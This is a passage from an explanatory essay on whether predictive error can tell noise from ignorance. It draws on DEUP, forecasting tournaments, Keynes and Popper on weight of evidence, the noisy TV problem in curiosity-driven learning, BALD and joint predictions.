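As a definition, excess loss works well. It is zero for the ambiguous scans and 0.693 for the clear-cut ones, which is what a measure of ignorance should give. The difficulty is in measuring it, and the solution depends on what the researcher knows about the noise:

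| What the researcher knows | What DEUP subtracts | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome has no noise, as when a fixed formula determines it | Nothing | An estimate of ignorance |
| Several outcomes for the same input, as when biologists repeat an experiment | The variance among the repeats | An estimate of ignorance |
| Neither | Nothing | An upper limit on ignorance |

When there is no noise, predictive error and ignorance are the same, and the original claim about confidence is right. When the researcher cannot estimate the noise, DEUP gives 0.693 for both groups of scans. Lahlou and colleagues consider this acceptable for ranking inputs if there is no reason to think some are much noisier than others. But if a hospital had both ambiguous scans and clear-cut ones that confused its model, the ranking could lead the hospital to collect more of the ambiguous scans, from which the model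 would learn nothing.

Even when researchers can estimate the noise, a modest mistake can matter. If they put the noise in the temperature example at 6 instead of 4, the estimated ignorance falls from 2.89 to 0.89. If they put it at 7, the estimated ignorance is negative, which is impossible for a true excess loss.

Kotelevskii and Panov also define ignorance as excess loss, but they replace the missing true probabilities with those of a range of models that are plausible given the training data. They then calculate how far apart the models' predictions are. This can fail completely for the clear-cut scans, for the same reason that disagreement within an ensemble can. If every plausible model predicts 50%, the distance between their predictions is zero, and so is the estimate of their ignorance.

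*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), which applies DEUP to a model that ranks shares, identifies a further limit. The second model learns from past losses under a mixture of market conditions, so it predicts the average loss over that mixture. Suppose the expected loss is 1 in calm markets and 9 in a crisis, the two are equally common in the training data, and the inputs look the same in both. The second model will then predict 5 every time, which is too high in calm markets and too low in a crisis.

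### Comparing forecasters on the same questions

Another reply avoids estimating the noise at all. If two forecasters answer the same questions, the noise floor is the same for both, so it disappears when one expected loss is subtracted from the other:

difference in expected loss = difference in excess loss

Suppose a new model assigns a 90% probability of needing a cast to the clear-cut scans that need one and 10% to those that don't. Its log loss is 0.105, compared with 0.693 for the old model. The difference of 0.588 is entirely a difference in ignorance, so the comparison shows that the old model was missing something. Comparing log losses also solves the problem of the desert novice, because a meteorologist who knew the desert's true chance of rain would score better there than the novice.

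We cannot tell from the comparison how much the better forecaster still has to learn. A difference of 0.02 could come from excess losses of 0.01 and 0.03, or of 0.31 and 0.33. Comparing a model with a simple baseline, such as a constant forecast of the average frequency, has the same weakness. For the X-rays, the model's 50% forecast is the average frequency, so it does no better than the baseline whether the scans are ambiguous or clear-cut.

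The forecasting website Metaculus makes comparisons of this kind between people and AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The difference was far too small to establish which team was better, because two equally good teams would produce a gap at least this large about 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935).

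The bots' scores relative to the professionals, where zero means equally good, have been:

| Tournament | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson concludes that the bots have improved since the first half of 2025. Comparing forecasters within each tournament cancels the noise floor, so it gives better evidence of improvement than a fall in the bots' raw error, which might only mean that the questions had become more predictable. But the size of the gap between forecasters depends on the questions, because very easy ones leave little room for one forecaster to do better than another.

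A head-to-head score near zero can also mean either that both teams are close to the noise floor, with little left to learn about the questions, or that both are far above it and about equally ignorant.

Noise still affects the comparison through luck, even though the noise floor cancels. Suppose the true chance of an event is 60%, and one forecaster says 60% while another says 50%. The first forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 lower than the second's if the event happens but 0.11 higher if it doesn't. The average advantage is only 0.01, and it takes nearly 400 independent questions like this for the expected advantage to reach twice its standard error.

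A comparison from the 2026 US midterm elections had only 16 questions. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the company's own forecasters with the prices on Polymarket, a betting market. With the race in Alaska still undecided, the company calculated average Brier scores for both possible results:

| | If the Democrat won Alaska | If the Republican won Alaska |
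|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment | 0.086 | 0.108 |
| Polymarket | 0.101 | 0.130 |
| Difference | 0.015 | 0.022 |

One result could raise both raw scores by more than a quarter without changing what either side had known the day before the election. The difference between the two scores kept the same sign, but it also depended partly on luck. In Iowa, Good Judgment gave the Democrat a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. He won, so Good Judgment scored better there, but if he had lost, Polymarket would have scored better by almost as much.

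Neither score shows how well a perfect forecaster would have done with the information available before the election. Astral Codex Ten suggests giving such comparisons a scale by including groups whose abilities people already understand, such as members of the public or CIA analysts. Readers could then see which group a bot matches in accuracy, but nobody knows how far even the best group is from the noise floor.

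## Does the difference matter if the prediction is the same?

A defender of predictive error can accept that it mixes noise with ignorance but argue that this does no harm, because two states of knowledge that give the same probabilities justify the same action, as they did for the concert organiser. Philosophers and statisticians have debated this since at least the 1920s, mostly using examples about coins, urns and tennis matches.

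### The weight of evidence

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the balance of evidence from its weight. The balance for or against a conclusion determines the conclusion's probability, while the weight is the total amount of relevant evidence on both sides. New evidence can lower the probability, but it always adds weight.

Keynes compares drawing a ball from two urns. We know that the first holds equal numbers of black and white balls. The second holds them in an unknown proportion, and each ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 for both, but that figure has more weight for the urn whose contents we know.

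Weight resembles a margin of error. Margins of error usually shrink as evidence accumulates, but Keynes pointed out that they don't always. Suppose someone who starts with no idea of a coin's bias sees eight heads in a row. They estimate the chance of heads at 90%, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. If the next toss is a tail, the estimate falls to 82% and the standard deviation rises to 11 points, even though they have more evidence.

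Keynes was not sure that weight had "much practical significance". He thought that someone who knows little should often find out more before acting, but he could see no principle for when to stop. He returned to the idea in a footnote in his later *General Theory*, where he explained that "very uncertain" does not mean "very improbable" and referred readers to his earlier chapter on weight (discussed in *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments*, 1990).

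### A paradox about a penny

*Bayesian issues in the 1950s* (Stigler, 2024) describes how the philosopher Karl Popper used a similar example in 1958 to attack the subjective theory of probability, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. Someone who has never seen a particular penny tossed gives heads a probability of 1/2. They then learn that a million tosses produced 500,000 heads, give or take 20, and they still say 1/2. Popper concluded that, according to the subjective theory, a million tosses have no bearing on the belief, which seems absurd. He called this the paradox of ideal evidence.

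A strict Bayesian, who represents all uncertainty with probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule, would say that the person's belief has changed even though they still give heads a probability of 1/2. The person has a distribution over the penny's possible chances of heads. If they start by considering every chance from 0 to 1 equally plausible, the distribution has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. After a million tosses, half of them heads, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is 0.0005.

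The American statistician Jimmie Savage wrote to Popper with a simpler way to see the change, which is to ask for the probability of two heads in a row. After the million tosses, it is 1/4. Before them it should be higher, because a head on the first toss would be some evidence that the penny favours heads. If θ is the penny's unknown chance of heads, then:

P(one head) = mean of θ

P(two heads) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

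The probability of one head depends only on the mean of θ, but the probability of two heads also depends on its variance, which reflects how little the person knows about the penny. When every value of θ is equally plausible, the variance is 1/12, so the probability of two heads is 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3.

Popper's reply did not address this argument, and he reprinted the paradox the following year almost unchanged. Stigler concludes that Popper was attacking a view that Bayesians did not hold. Popper assumed that they measured belief on a single scale, like temperature, but they reasoned with whole distributions. His paradox is still a problem for anyone who uses a single scale, such as the expected loss on the next toss, which is the same before and after the million tosses.

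Some philosophers answer Popper by giving up exact probabilities. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, measures weight by how imprecise a probability is. On this kind of approach, a person with no evidence about the penny might give heads a wide range of probabilities, and that range would narrow towards 1/2 as the tosses accumulate.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes kept exact probabilities but added a second layer. In *The Ap distribution and rule of succession* (2003), a chapter of his textbook on probability, he gave a probability of about 1/2 both to an honest penny landing heads and to there once having been life on Mars. Five tails in a row would not change his mind about the penny, but one new fact about Mars might completely change his mind about life there.

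Jaynes represented the difference with propositions A_p, each stating that the probability of a claim A is p, regardless of anything else one has learned. A person distributes their belief over the possible values of p, and their probability for A is the mean of that distribution. For the penny, almost all the belief is close to p = 1/2, so a few tosses hardly move the mean. For life on Mars, the belief is spread widely, so new evidence can move the mean a long way. Jaynes also saw the distribution as a kind of memory, because a reasoner who stores it can forget the individual facts behind it.

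A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Ap distribution* points out that ordinary Bayesian statistics already expresses this idea as an unknown parameter, such as θ. Jaynes's version is broader because he also applied it to questions where nobody can repeat the trial, such as life on Mars.

### Three tennis matches

The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin asked in 1982 whether such differences should affect a bet. In their example, Miss Julie is considering bets on three tennis matches, and she gives every player a 50% chance of winning. She knows a great deal about the players in the first match and expects it to be very even. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she has heard that one player is excellent and the other is an amateur, but not which is which.

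Savage's question about two heads in a row also separates the matches:

| | Chance that a named player wins | Chance that the same player also wins a rematch |
|---|---|---|
| Even match | 50% | 25% of winning both |
| Unknown players | 50% | 33% of winning both |
| One-sided match | 50% | 50% of winning both |

(The 33% assumes that Julie considers every chance of winning equally plausible for the named player, and the last row assumes that the excellent player always beats the amateur.)

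Gärdenfors and Sahlin thought that a sensible person might accept a bet on the even match and refuse the same bet on the others. In their proposal, Julie considers every probability that her knowledge doesn't seriously rule out. She works out each option's expected payoff under the least favourable of these probabilities, and chooses the option with the highest result. Suppose a €4 ticket pays €10 if a named player wins. In the even match, its expected profit is €1. If Julie can't rule out any probability between 20% and 80% for the unknown players, the expected loss could be as much as €2, so she refuses the ticket.

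A strict Bayesian would buy the ticket in all three matches, and can point out that Julie's caution can make her miss a sure profit. Suppose a bookmaker offers her a ticket on one of the unknown players and then, after she refuses, an equally priced ticket on the opponent. If she refuses that too, she has turned down two tickets that together would have cost €8 and paid €10 whoever won.

The Bayesian can also explain why refusing is often wise. In the one-sided match, the bookmaker probably knows who the better player is, so the offer of a ticket is evidence that the ticket will lose. Julie's probability that it will win should then be below 50%, which is reason enough to refuse.

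### Ten heads in a row

Suppose a newcomer and a veteran are watching the same coin. The newcomer considers every probability of heads equally plausible. The veteran's opinion carries as much weight as 1,000 earlier tosses, half of them heads. Statisticians write these opinions as Beta(1,1) and Beta(500,500), where the two numbers act like counts of heads and tails. Someone who starts with Beta(a,b) and then sees h heads in n tosses assigns a probability of (a + h)/(a + b + n) to heads on the next toss.

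| | Newcomer | Veteran |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the next toss is heads | 50% | 50% |
| Log loss on the next toss, heads or tails | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Probability that the next ten tosses are all heads | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| Probability of another head after ten heads | 91.7% | 50.5% |

The next toss can't distinguish the newcomer from the veteran, because both receive the same penalty whether it lands heads or tails. But after ten heads in a row, the newcomer puts the probability of heads at 11/12, while the veteran puts it at 510/1,010.

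Which of them predicts better depends on the coin. If it is fair and the ten heads were luck, the newcomer's expected Brier score on the next toss is 0.42 and the veteran's is 0.25. If the coin has heads on both sides, the newcomer scores 0.007 and the veteran 0.245. The veteran's steadiness is an advantage only if the 1,000 tosses really happened and were made with this coin.

### When the source changes the action

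The defender of predictive error is right that the difference doesn't matter for a single bet with no chance to learn. A ticket that pays €10 if the next toss is heads is worth €5 to both the newcomer and the veteran.

Now suppose that a player wins €100 for correctly calling one toss, and can watch some other tosses of the coin first. The expected winnings, by each person's own probabilities, are:

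| Tosses watched first | Newcomer | Veteran |
|---|---|---|
| None | €50.00 | €50.00 |
| 1 | €66.67 | €50.05 |
| 10 | €72.73 | €50.12 |
| No limit | €75.00 | €51.26 |

The newcomer should pay up to €16.67 to watch one toss, while the veteran should pay no more than five cents. This calculation also supplies the principle Keynes was missing, which is to stop gathering evidence when more of it is worth less than it costs. Applying the principle requires looking several tosses ahead. After watching one toss, the newcomer gains nothing from a second alone, because it can cancel the first but not outweigh it, yet a second and third together are worth €3.33.

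The source of uncertainty also matters for bets on a series. Suppose each person receives €10 for every head in the next ten tosses. Both expect €50, but the newcomer sees an 18% chance of ending up with €10 or less, while the veteran sees only a 1.1% chance. Noise tends to average out over many tosses, but a mistake about the coin affects every toss. For the same reason, an insurer can cover thousands of independent house fires more safely than thousands of houses that share one poorly understood flood risk.

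Whether to defer to someone else also depends on the source of the uncertainty. In the earlier X-ray example, a model gives every scan a 50% chance of leading to a cast. If a wrong decision costs €1,000, relying on the model costs an average of €500 per scan. A radiologist who charges €100 per scan would read clear-cut scans correctly, reducing the cost to €100. If the scans are ambiguous, the radiologist would still be wrong half the time, and the average cost would rise to €600. The hospital should therefore hire the radiologist only if the scans are clear-cut, but it can't tell this from the model's predictions and errors, which are identical in both cases.

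A strict Bayesian can accept all of this, because the aim is still to minimise expected loss. But the calculation needs probabilities for other events, such as what the next toss or the radiologist would reveal, and a score for one prediction at a time doesn't test those. (Theorems connect good decisions with joint predictions, which give probabilities to combinations of outcomes.)

### The noisy TV problem

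Some machine learning systems treat prediction error as a sign of ignorance and act on it. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. When the task offers few rewards, designers can add a "curiosity" reward that grows with the agent's error in predicting what it will observe next. This should lead the agent towards places it has not yet learned about.

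In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with only this reward in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. With one version of the reward, agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, although their training never used the game score. In Breakout, for example, hitting bricks earns points and also creates more complicated patterns, which are harder to predict.

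The researchers also tested agents in a maze with a TV they could control. Changing the picture gave the agents something they could not predict, so they could earn rewards without exploring. The TV slowed learning drastically, but some agents still learned the maze eventually. This result is milder than the usual description of the problem, in which the agent watches the TV forever.

The reward fails because the agent receives it for error that more watching cannot reduce. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) notes that watching the TV adds no value of information, even though the agent's error is highest there. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) concludes that predictive error is not a good measure of an agent's lack of understanding when the environment is random.

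Researchers knew of the problem long before 2018. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the original reward for high error and its first replacement, a reward for reducing error, to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. The method in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) also rewards learning progress. Other methods reward disagreement within an ensemble, or have the agent predict something without noise, such as the output of a fixed, randomly generated network.

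*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) sets the reward to the model's current error minus an estimate of the error that will remain when learning is complete. A second network, the critic, learns this estimate from the errors left after each update of the main model. Suppose the error in an unexplored corridor is 9 and will fall to 0, while the error in front of the TV is 10 and will stay there. Rewarding raw error would favour the TV, but the new reward is 9 for the corridor and 0 for the TV.

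In a simulated grid with both learnable and random areas, this method produced more accurate models in less time than raw error, visit counts or the random-network method. The grid was deliberately simple, so the result is weak evidence about more complex environments.

Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that their critic measures both noise and any error that the particular model cannot learn to avoid. If a model cannot learn to read the clear-cut X-rays, the critic would give those X-rays the same estimate as the ambiguous ones. An agent deciding what to study can treat the two kinds alike because it would learn nothing from either, but a hospital deciding whether to call a radiologist needs to tell them apart.

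### Reporting resilience

Forecasters often signal that they have little evidence with vague phrases such as "roughly 40%" or "fairly unlikely". This discards information, and readers interpret the words differently. Some forecasters propose giving an exact probability and its resilience, which is how far they expect it to move with more evidence. (The philosopher Brian Skyrms wrote about "resiliency" in 1977.) For example, a forecaster might give a 37% chance of a rail strike and add that another day of research would probably move the figure by about ten points.

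Forecasters cannot know which way more research will move their forecast. A forecaster who expects to reach 45% on average after more research should say 45% now. In the coin example, one more toss would move the newcomer's 50% up or down by 16.7 points, and the veteran's by 0.05. In the €100 game, watching that toss is worth about €16.70 to the newcomer and €0.05 to the veteran, so a player can use resilience to decide how much to pay to watch. The points and euros match exactly only because both people start at 50%. A forecast of 95% could move by several points without changing anyone's bet.

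One objection is that people may take a figure like 37% as a sign of expertise and ignore the warning that follows. Supporters reply that the warning corrects this impression. Their reply seems more plausible for readers used to forecasts than for the general public.

Resilience also depends on the kind of evidence. The veteran's 50% would hardly move after ten more tosses, but it would jump to 0% or 100% as soon as the toss being forecast landed. An hour's thought, an expert's opinion and next week's news could each move a forecast by a different amount, so the forecaster has to say which one they mean. *Disentangling some important forecasting concepts terms*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also excludes changes caused by a loss of forecasting ability, such as after a brain injury.

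More seriously, stubbornness can make a forecast as resilient as evidence can. Suppose someone who has never seen a coin gives one head a probability of 1/2, two heads in a row 1/4, three 1/8 and so on. Their forecast for the next toss would stay at 50% even after a thousand heads in a row. In the letter to Popper that Stigler reproduces, Savage said that evidence does not affect such a person's opinions.

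## Is the line between noise and ignorance real?

The case against predictive error assumes that noise and ignorance are different things, which a determinist would deny. If prior causes fix every event, a coin toss is uncertain only because nobody has measured it well enough, and what statisticians call noise is ignorance of finer detail. Predictive error could not then be faulted for mixing noise with ignorance.

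### The argument from determinism

Laplace's *Essay on probabilities* (1814) is the classic statement of the view that noise is only ignorance. Comets had once seemed to come and go without order, but the astronomer Alexis Clairaut calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb one comet's path and predicted its return in 1759 to within about a month. Laplace argued that a single molecule of air follows a path just as certain as a planet's, and that the only difference is our ignorance. He imagined an intellect, later nicknamed Laplace's demon, that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could analyse them all. Nothing would be uncertain to the demon, so its log loss on coin tosses would be zero.

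Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the coin toss as their standard example of noise that no further information can reduce, but they add "except Laplace's demon".

Physicists haven't settled whether such a demon is possible even in principle. On the most widely taught interpretation of quantum mechanics, the moment a radioactive atom decays is random even for someone who knows everything about the atom, but other interpretations are deterministic. Even determinism would not make prediction practical. If errors in a chaotic system double every second, measuring its starting state a thousand times more precisely extends a good forecast by only about ten seconds.

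A determinist could still use the argument to defend predictive error. The noise floor is zero for every event when measured against the demon, so all of a model's expected loss is excess loss, and error measures ignorance exactly. This is consistent, but it makes the measure much less useful. A forecaster who says 50% for a fair coin would count as equally ignorant as one who says 50% for a coin with two heads, although anyone could correct the second forecast by turning the coin over. The hospital with the X-ray model needs to know how much of the model's error a radiologist, or someone else it could hire, could realistically remove.

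### A choice made by the modeller

Structural engineers face the same question when they estimate the chance that a building will fail. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees no such way. The same uncertainty can therefore be noise in one model and ignorance in another. Some recent work uses a similar definition, such as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), which describes noise as randomness that is "treated as irreducible within the chosen modelling framework".

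Wind is a typical case. Engineers usually treat the strength of next winter's gusts as noise, but *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* points out that they have to estimate the wind's long-term statistics from past records. They are therefore partly ignorant about the noise itself, and more records would reduce that ignorance.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen think the distinction between noise and ignorance is worth making, even though it depends on the model, because engineers can use it to identify which uncertainties they could reduce. More importantly, ignorance can make events depend on one another. Suppose a power station has three backup pumps, each with a 10% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent noise, the chance that all three fail is 0.1³ = 0.1%. Now suppose the pumps come from a single batch, which is equally likely to be sound, with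 no failures, or faulty, with a 20% failure rate. Each pump still has a 10% chance of failing, but the chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.4%. An engineer who treated this ignorance as independent noise would underestimate the chance of losing all three pumps by a factor of four.

Their definition depends on what the modeller happens to foresee, which is a weakness. An engineer who has never thought of testing the batch would call the pump failures noise. To avoid this, the distinction between noise and ignorance has to depend on something more definite than the modeller's imagination.

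### Coins of two colours

A large bag holds equal numbers of red and blue coins. Red coins land heads 90% of the time and blue coins 10% of the time. Someone draws coins at random and tosses each one once.

A forecaster who cannot see the colours does best by saying 50% every time, which gives a log loss of 0.693. A forecaster who sees the colours and knows both probabilities says 90% or 10%, which gives an expected log loss of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325. The difference of 0.368 is noise if the inputs leave out the colour, because even the best forecaster with those inputs would incur it. With the same coins, it is ignorance if the inputs include the colour and the forecaster still says 50%.

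Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give a general formula for this, and illustrate it with the same two probabilities. Let A and B be two levels of information, where B includes everything in A. Under any proper scoring rule, a forecast that uses only A has an expected loss of:

(excess loss compared with the best forecast from A) + (excess loss of the best forecast from A compared with the best from B) + (noise floor given B)

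The proof applies the split into noise floor and excess loss twice. The first split uses A as the inputs, and the second divides A's noise floor into the last two terms.

Suppose a forecaster ignores the colours and says 60% for every coin. The Brier score is easier to follow here than log loss. The best forecast without the colours is 50%, so the first term is 0.1² = 0.01. The second is the squared gap between 50% and the true probability for each colour, 0.4² = 0.16, and the third is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The total is 0.26, but how much of it is noise depends on the inputs:

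| Inputs | Best forecast | Noise floor | Excess loss of the 60% forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the coin | 50% | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| The coin's colour | 90% or 10% | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Everything that affects the toss, if determinism is true | 100% or 0% | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The total in the last column stays the same wherever one draws the line, which an advocate of predictive error can count in that measure's favour. But each of the three terms has to be reduced in a different way. Recalibrating the forecaster, so that 60% becomes 50%, removes only the 0.01. Removing the 0.16 requires a forecast that uses the colour, and reducing the 0.09 requires measuring something more about the toss. Under log loss, the middle term is 0.368, which is also the mutual information between colour and outcome, a standard measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty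 about the other.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that adding inputs generally reduces noise but increases ignorance, because the model has more to learn. Under log loss, estimating a probability from n tosses leads to an excess loss of roughly 1/(2n). With 100 past tosses, a forecaster who ignores colour estimates one probability and has an excess loss of about 0.005. A forecaster who uses colour estimates two, from about 50 tosses each, and has an excess loss of about 0.01. The extra 0.005 is small compared with the 0.368 of noise that using colour removes, but if both colours behaved alike, using colour would add that loss without removing any noise.

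The amount of noise also depends on the question. Yan and Rahal observe that it is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than three elections from now, and that predicting whether someone will have a child involves a different amount of noise from predicting when.

Researchers disagree about whether the line should also depend on the model. Suppose the inputs include the colour, but the model can only give one probability for all coins, so more data would not help it. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) describe one school that would count the resulting 0.368 as noise, because no model of that type can remove it, and another that would not, because a different type of model could. The second view is better suited to judging whether to trust a model, because under the first a designer could have a model's ignorance counted as noise by making the model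 too simple to learn.

### Reducible by what?

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that much of the confusion comes from using two words, "aleatoric" and "epistemic", for many quantities. Writers have used "aleatoric" for the spread of the training data, the spread of the test data and the uncertainty that would remain in a model's forecast after unlimited data, among other things. These quantities can differ widely. If a model is trained on tosses of a fair coin and tested on tosses of a two-headed one, the spread is 0.693 in the training data and zero in the test data.

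The term "epistemic" is no clearer. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a learner who has ruled out all but two hypotheses, that an outcome is certain to happen and that it is certain not to. The learner's ignorance is at its maximum under one common definition, because the two hypotheses disagree completely, but close to its minimum under another, because only two remain.

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose asking how far a forecast's uncertainty would fall if the model received more data. Write pₙ for the forecast after n observations and h(pₙ) for its stated uncertainty, the expected loss if the forecast is true. After m further observations:

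expected reduction = h(pₙ) − E[h(pₙ₊ₘ)]

E is the average over the new data that the chosen source might supply. As m grows without limit, this splits the present uncertainty in two:

h(pₙ) = reducible part + irreducible part

The irreducible part is E[h(p∞)], the average uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data. To calculate it, one has to specify a loss, a method of learning from data and a source of new data. For a forecaster who starts at 50% and uses log loss, the coins give:

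| Source of new data | Method of learning | Reducible | Irreducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses without colours | One probability for all coins | 0 | 0.693 |
| Tosses with colours | One probability for all coins | 0 | 0.693 |
| Tosses with colours | One probability for each colour | 0.368 | 0.325 |
| Complete measurements of each toss, if determinism is true | The demon's calculations | 0.693 | 0 |

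(In the last three rows, the new data include the colour or measurements of the coin that the forecaster has to predict.)

The formula doesn't assume that true randomness exists. It refers only to forecasts, losses and data that someone might gather, so a determinist and someone who believes in true randomness can agree on every figure in the first three rows. It also relies on a stated source of data instead of the modeller's foresight. However, the second row counts error caused by a model's rigidity as irreducible, so someone deciding whether to replace the model should compare that row with the third.

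Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that leaving out the source leads to a contradiction. Young's example can be put in terms of coins. A factory has two machines. The first makes fair coins. The second makes coins that either all have a 90% chance of heads or all have a 10% chance, depending on a setting that nobody wrote down. A forecaster has to predict how a coin from the second machine will land but can only test coins from the first.

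A million tests would leave the forecast at 50% and the ignorance about the setting at 0.368. One toss of a coin from the second machine would move the forecast to 82% or 18% and reduce the ignorance to 0.146. Many papers define ignorance as the uncertainty that more training data would remove, which is zero here. But they measure it as the information the unknown setting carries about the outcome, which is 0.368. Young therefore separates ignorance that more of the same data would remove from ignorance that only a different source would remove. Without that distinction, a team might spend its whole budget testing the wrong machine.

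The formula of Bickford Smith and colleagues has its own limit, because h measures the uncertainty in the model's forecasts, not their accuracy. Suppose a model is trained on one toss of a fair coin and then predicts with certainty that every later toss will land the same way. Its uncertainty falls from 0.693 to zero, so the formula classes all of the original uncertainty as reducible, although the forecasts have become much worse. A fall in h is an improvement only if the new forecasts also score well against actual outcomes.

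### How far BALD can miss

Nobody has unlimited data, so in practice researchers have to estimate the reducible part. A common estimate is BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. It applies to a model that keeps many hypotheses and weights them by plausibility:

BALD = entropy of the averaged forecast − average entropy of the hypotheses' separate forecasts

The newcomer from the earlier coin example, who considers every probability of heads equally plausible, shows how it works. The averaged forecast is 50%, with an entropy of 0.693. The separate hypotheses have an average entropy of 0.5, so BALD is 0.193. The reduction that would actually follow from unlimited tosses depends on the coin:

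| Coin | Entropy after unlimited tosses | Actual reduction | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.693 | 0 | 0.193 |
| 90% heads | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.193 |
| Two-headed | 0 | 0.693 | 0.193 |

BALD is exactly right on average if someone picks the coin the way the newcomer supposes, with every probability of heads equally likely, but it can be far off for any particular coin. When Bickford Smith and colleagues simulated a fair coin and a bell-curve process, they found that these errors were large with little data and shrank as data accumulated. They also note that in some earlier studies, assuming all the uncertainty would eventually vanish would have been more accurate than using BALD.

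BALD is still useful for choosing which data to collect. In their experiments, models learned better from examples chosen by BALD than from examples chosen by total entropy, even though total entropy was the better estimate of the long-run reduction. They suggest that BALD comes closer than total entropy to measuring how much the model will learn about its parameters from the next observation. For the newcomer, BALD measures this exactly, because one toss yields 0.193 of information about the coin's bias whether it lands heads or tails, whatever that bias is.

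The result also depends on how a researcher generates the hypotheses. Young trained ensembles of eight small neural networks on a problem with 0.368 of ignorance. The ensembles' BALD estimate was 0.231 early in training and 0.00035 at the end, because the networks had all converged on the same hedged forecast. (Kirchhof and colleagues also cite benchmarks in which estimates of noise and ignorance rise and fall almost together.)

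### What the critic can still claim

The determinist's objection does weaken one version of the counterargument. Coin tosses have no single noise floor, so a critic who calls a model's error "mostly noise" without naming the inputs has not made a definite claim. But whether or not the universe is deterministic, the noise floor is a fixed number once the inputs are specified, and so is the amount of reducible uncertainty once the source of new data and the learning method are also specified.

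Predictive error doesn't separate noise from ignorance, for the same reason it couldn't separate the ambiguous X-rays from the clear-cut ones. A model that predicts a 50% chance of heads for every coin has a log loss of 0.693 on both the bag of red and blue coins and a bag of fair ones.

Anyone with a record of the colours could tell the two bags apart by counting heads separately for each colour. This is a good reason to keep the inputs alongside the errors, but it helps only with features that someone thought to record. If the coins differed in weight instead of colour and nobody had weighed them, the whole 0.693 would be noise relative to the recorded inputs, and nobody could tell from the list of errors that weighing the coins could remove more than half of it.

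## Can error on several outcomes at once tell noise from ignorance?

Tossing each coin twice can show a difference between bags of coins that single tosses can't. If all the coins in a bag are fair, the two tosses agree half of the time. If half of the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%, the two tosses agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, even if nobody has weighed the coins or looked at their colours. An advocate of predictive error can therefore still judge a model by its error, but on joint predictions, which give a probability to each combination of several outcomes.

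### Rabbit or duck

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, introduce the idea with a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck. A neural network has to predict which label a random person would choose, and it gives each a 50% chance. Perhaps people are evenly divided. Or perhaps they nearly all agree, and the network hasn't had enough data to learn which label they use. The two cases differ in what the network should predict for two people looking at the same drawing:

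| | Both "rabbit" | "Rabbit", then "duck" | "Duck", then "rabbit" | Both "duck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are evenly divided | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| People agree, but the network doesn't know on what | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Hearing one person's label would make the next person's label certain in the second row, but wouldn't change the prediction in the first. Savage's question about two heads in a row distinguished the newcomer from the veteran in the same way.

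The joint log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the combination that occurred. Suppose two doctors independently judge each of the X-ray scans from the earlier example, and three models all give a 50% chance that any one doctor will recommend a cast. Each model has a log loss of 0.693 on single opinions, for both the ambiguous and the clear-cut scans. Their expected losses on pairs are different:

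| Chance the model gives to the doctors agreeing | Ambiguous scans | Clear-cut scans |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (treats the opinions as independent) | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| 67% (considers every true probability equally plausible) | 1.445 | 1.099 |
| 100% (treats every scan as clear-cut) | Infinite | 0.693 |

The first model has the same joint loss on both groups, so that loss alone is no more informative than before, but comparing models helps. On the clear-cut scans, the third model has half the first model's loss, which proves that the first was missing something. On the ambiguous scans, no model has a lower loss than one that treats the opinions as independent, and the third model's loss becomes infinite as soon as two doctors disagree.

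### Two theorems about decisions

Osband and colleagues prove that this difference can matter to someone who acts on the predictions. Their first theorem is that a model can have the lowest possible loss on single outcomes and still lead to decisions no better than guessing.

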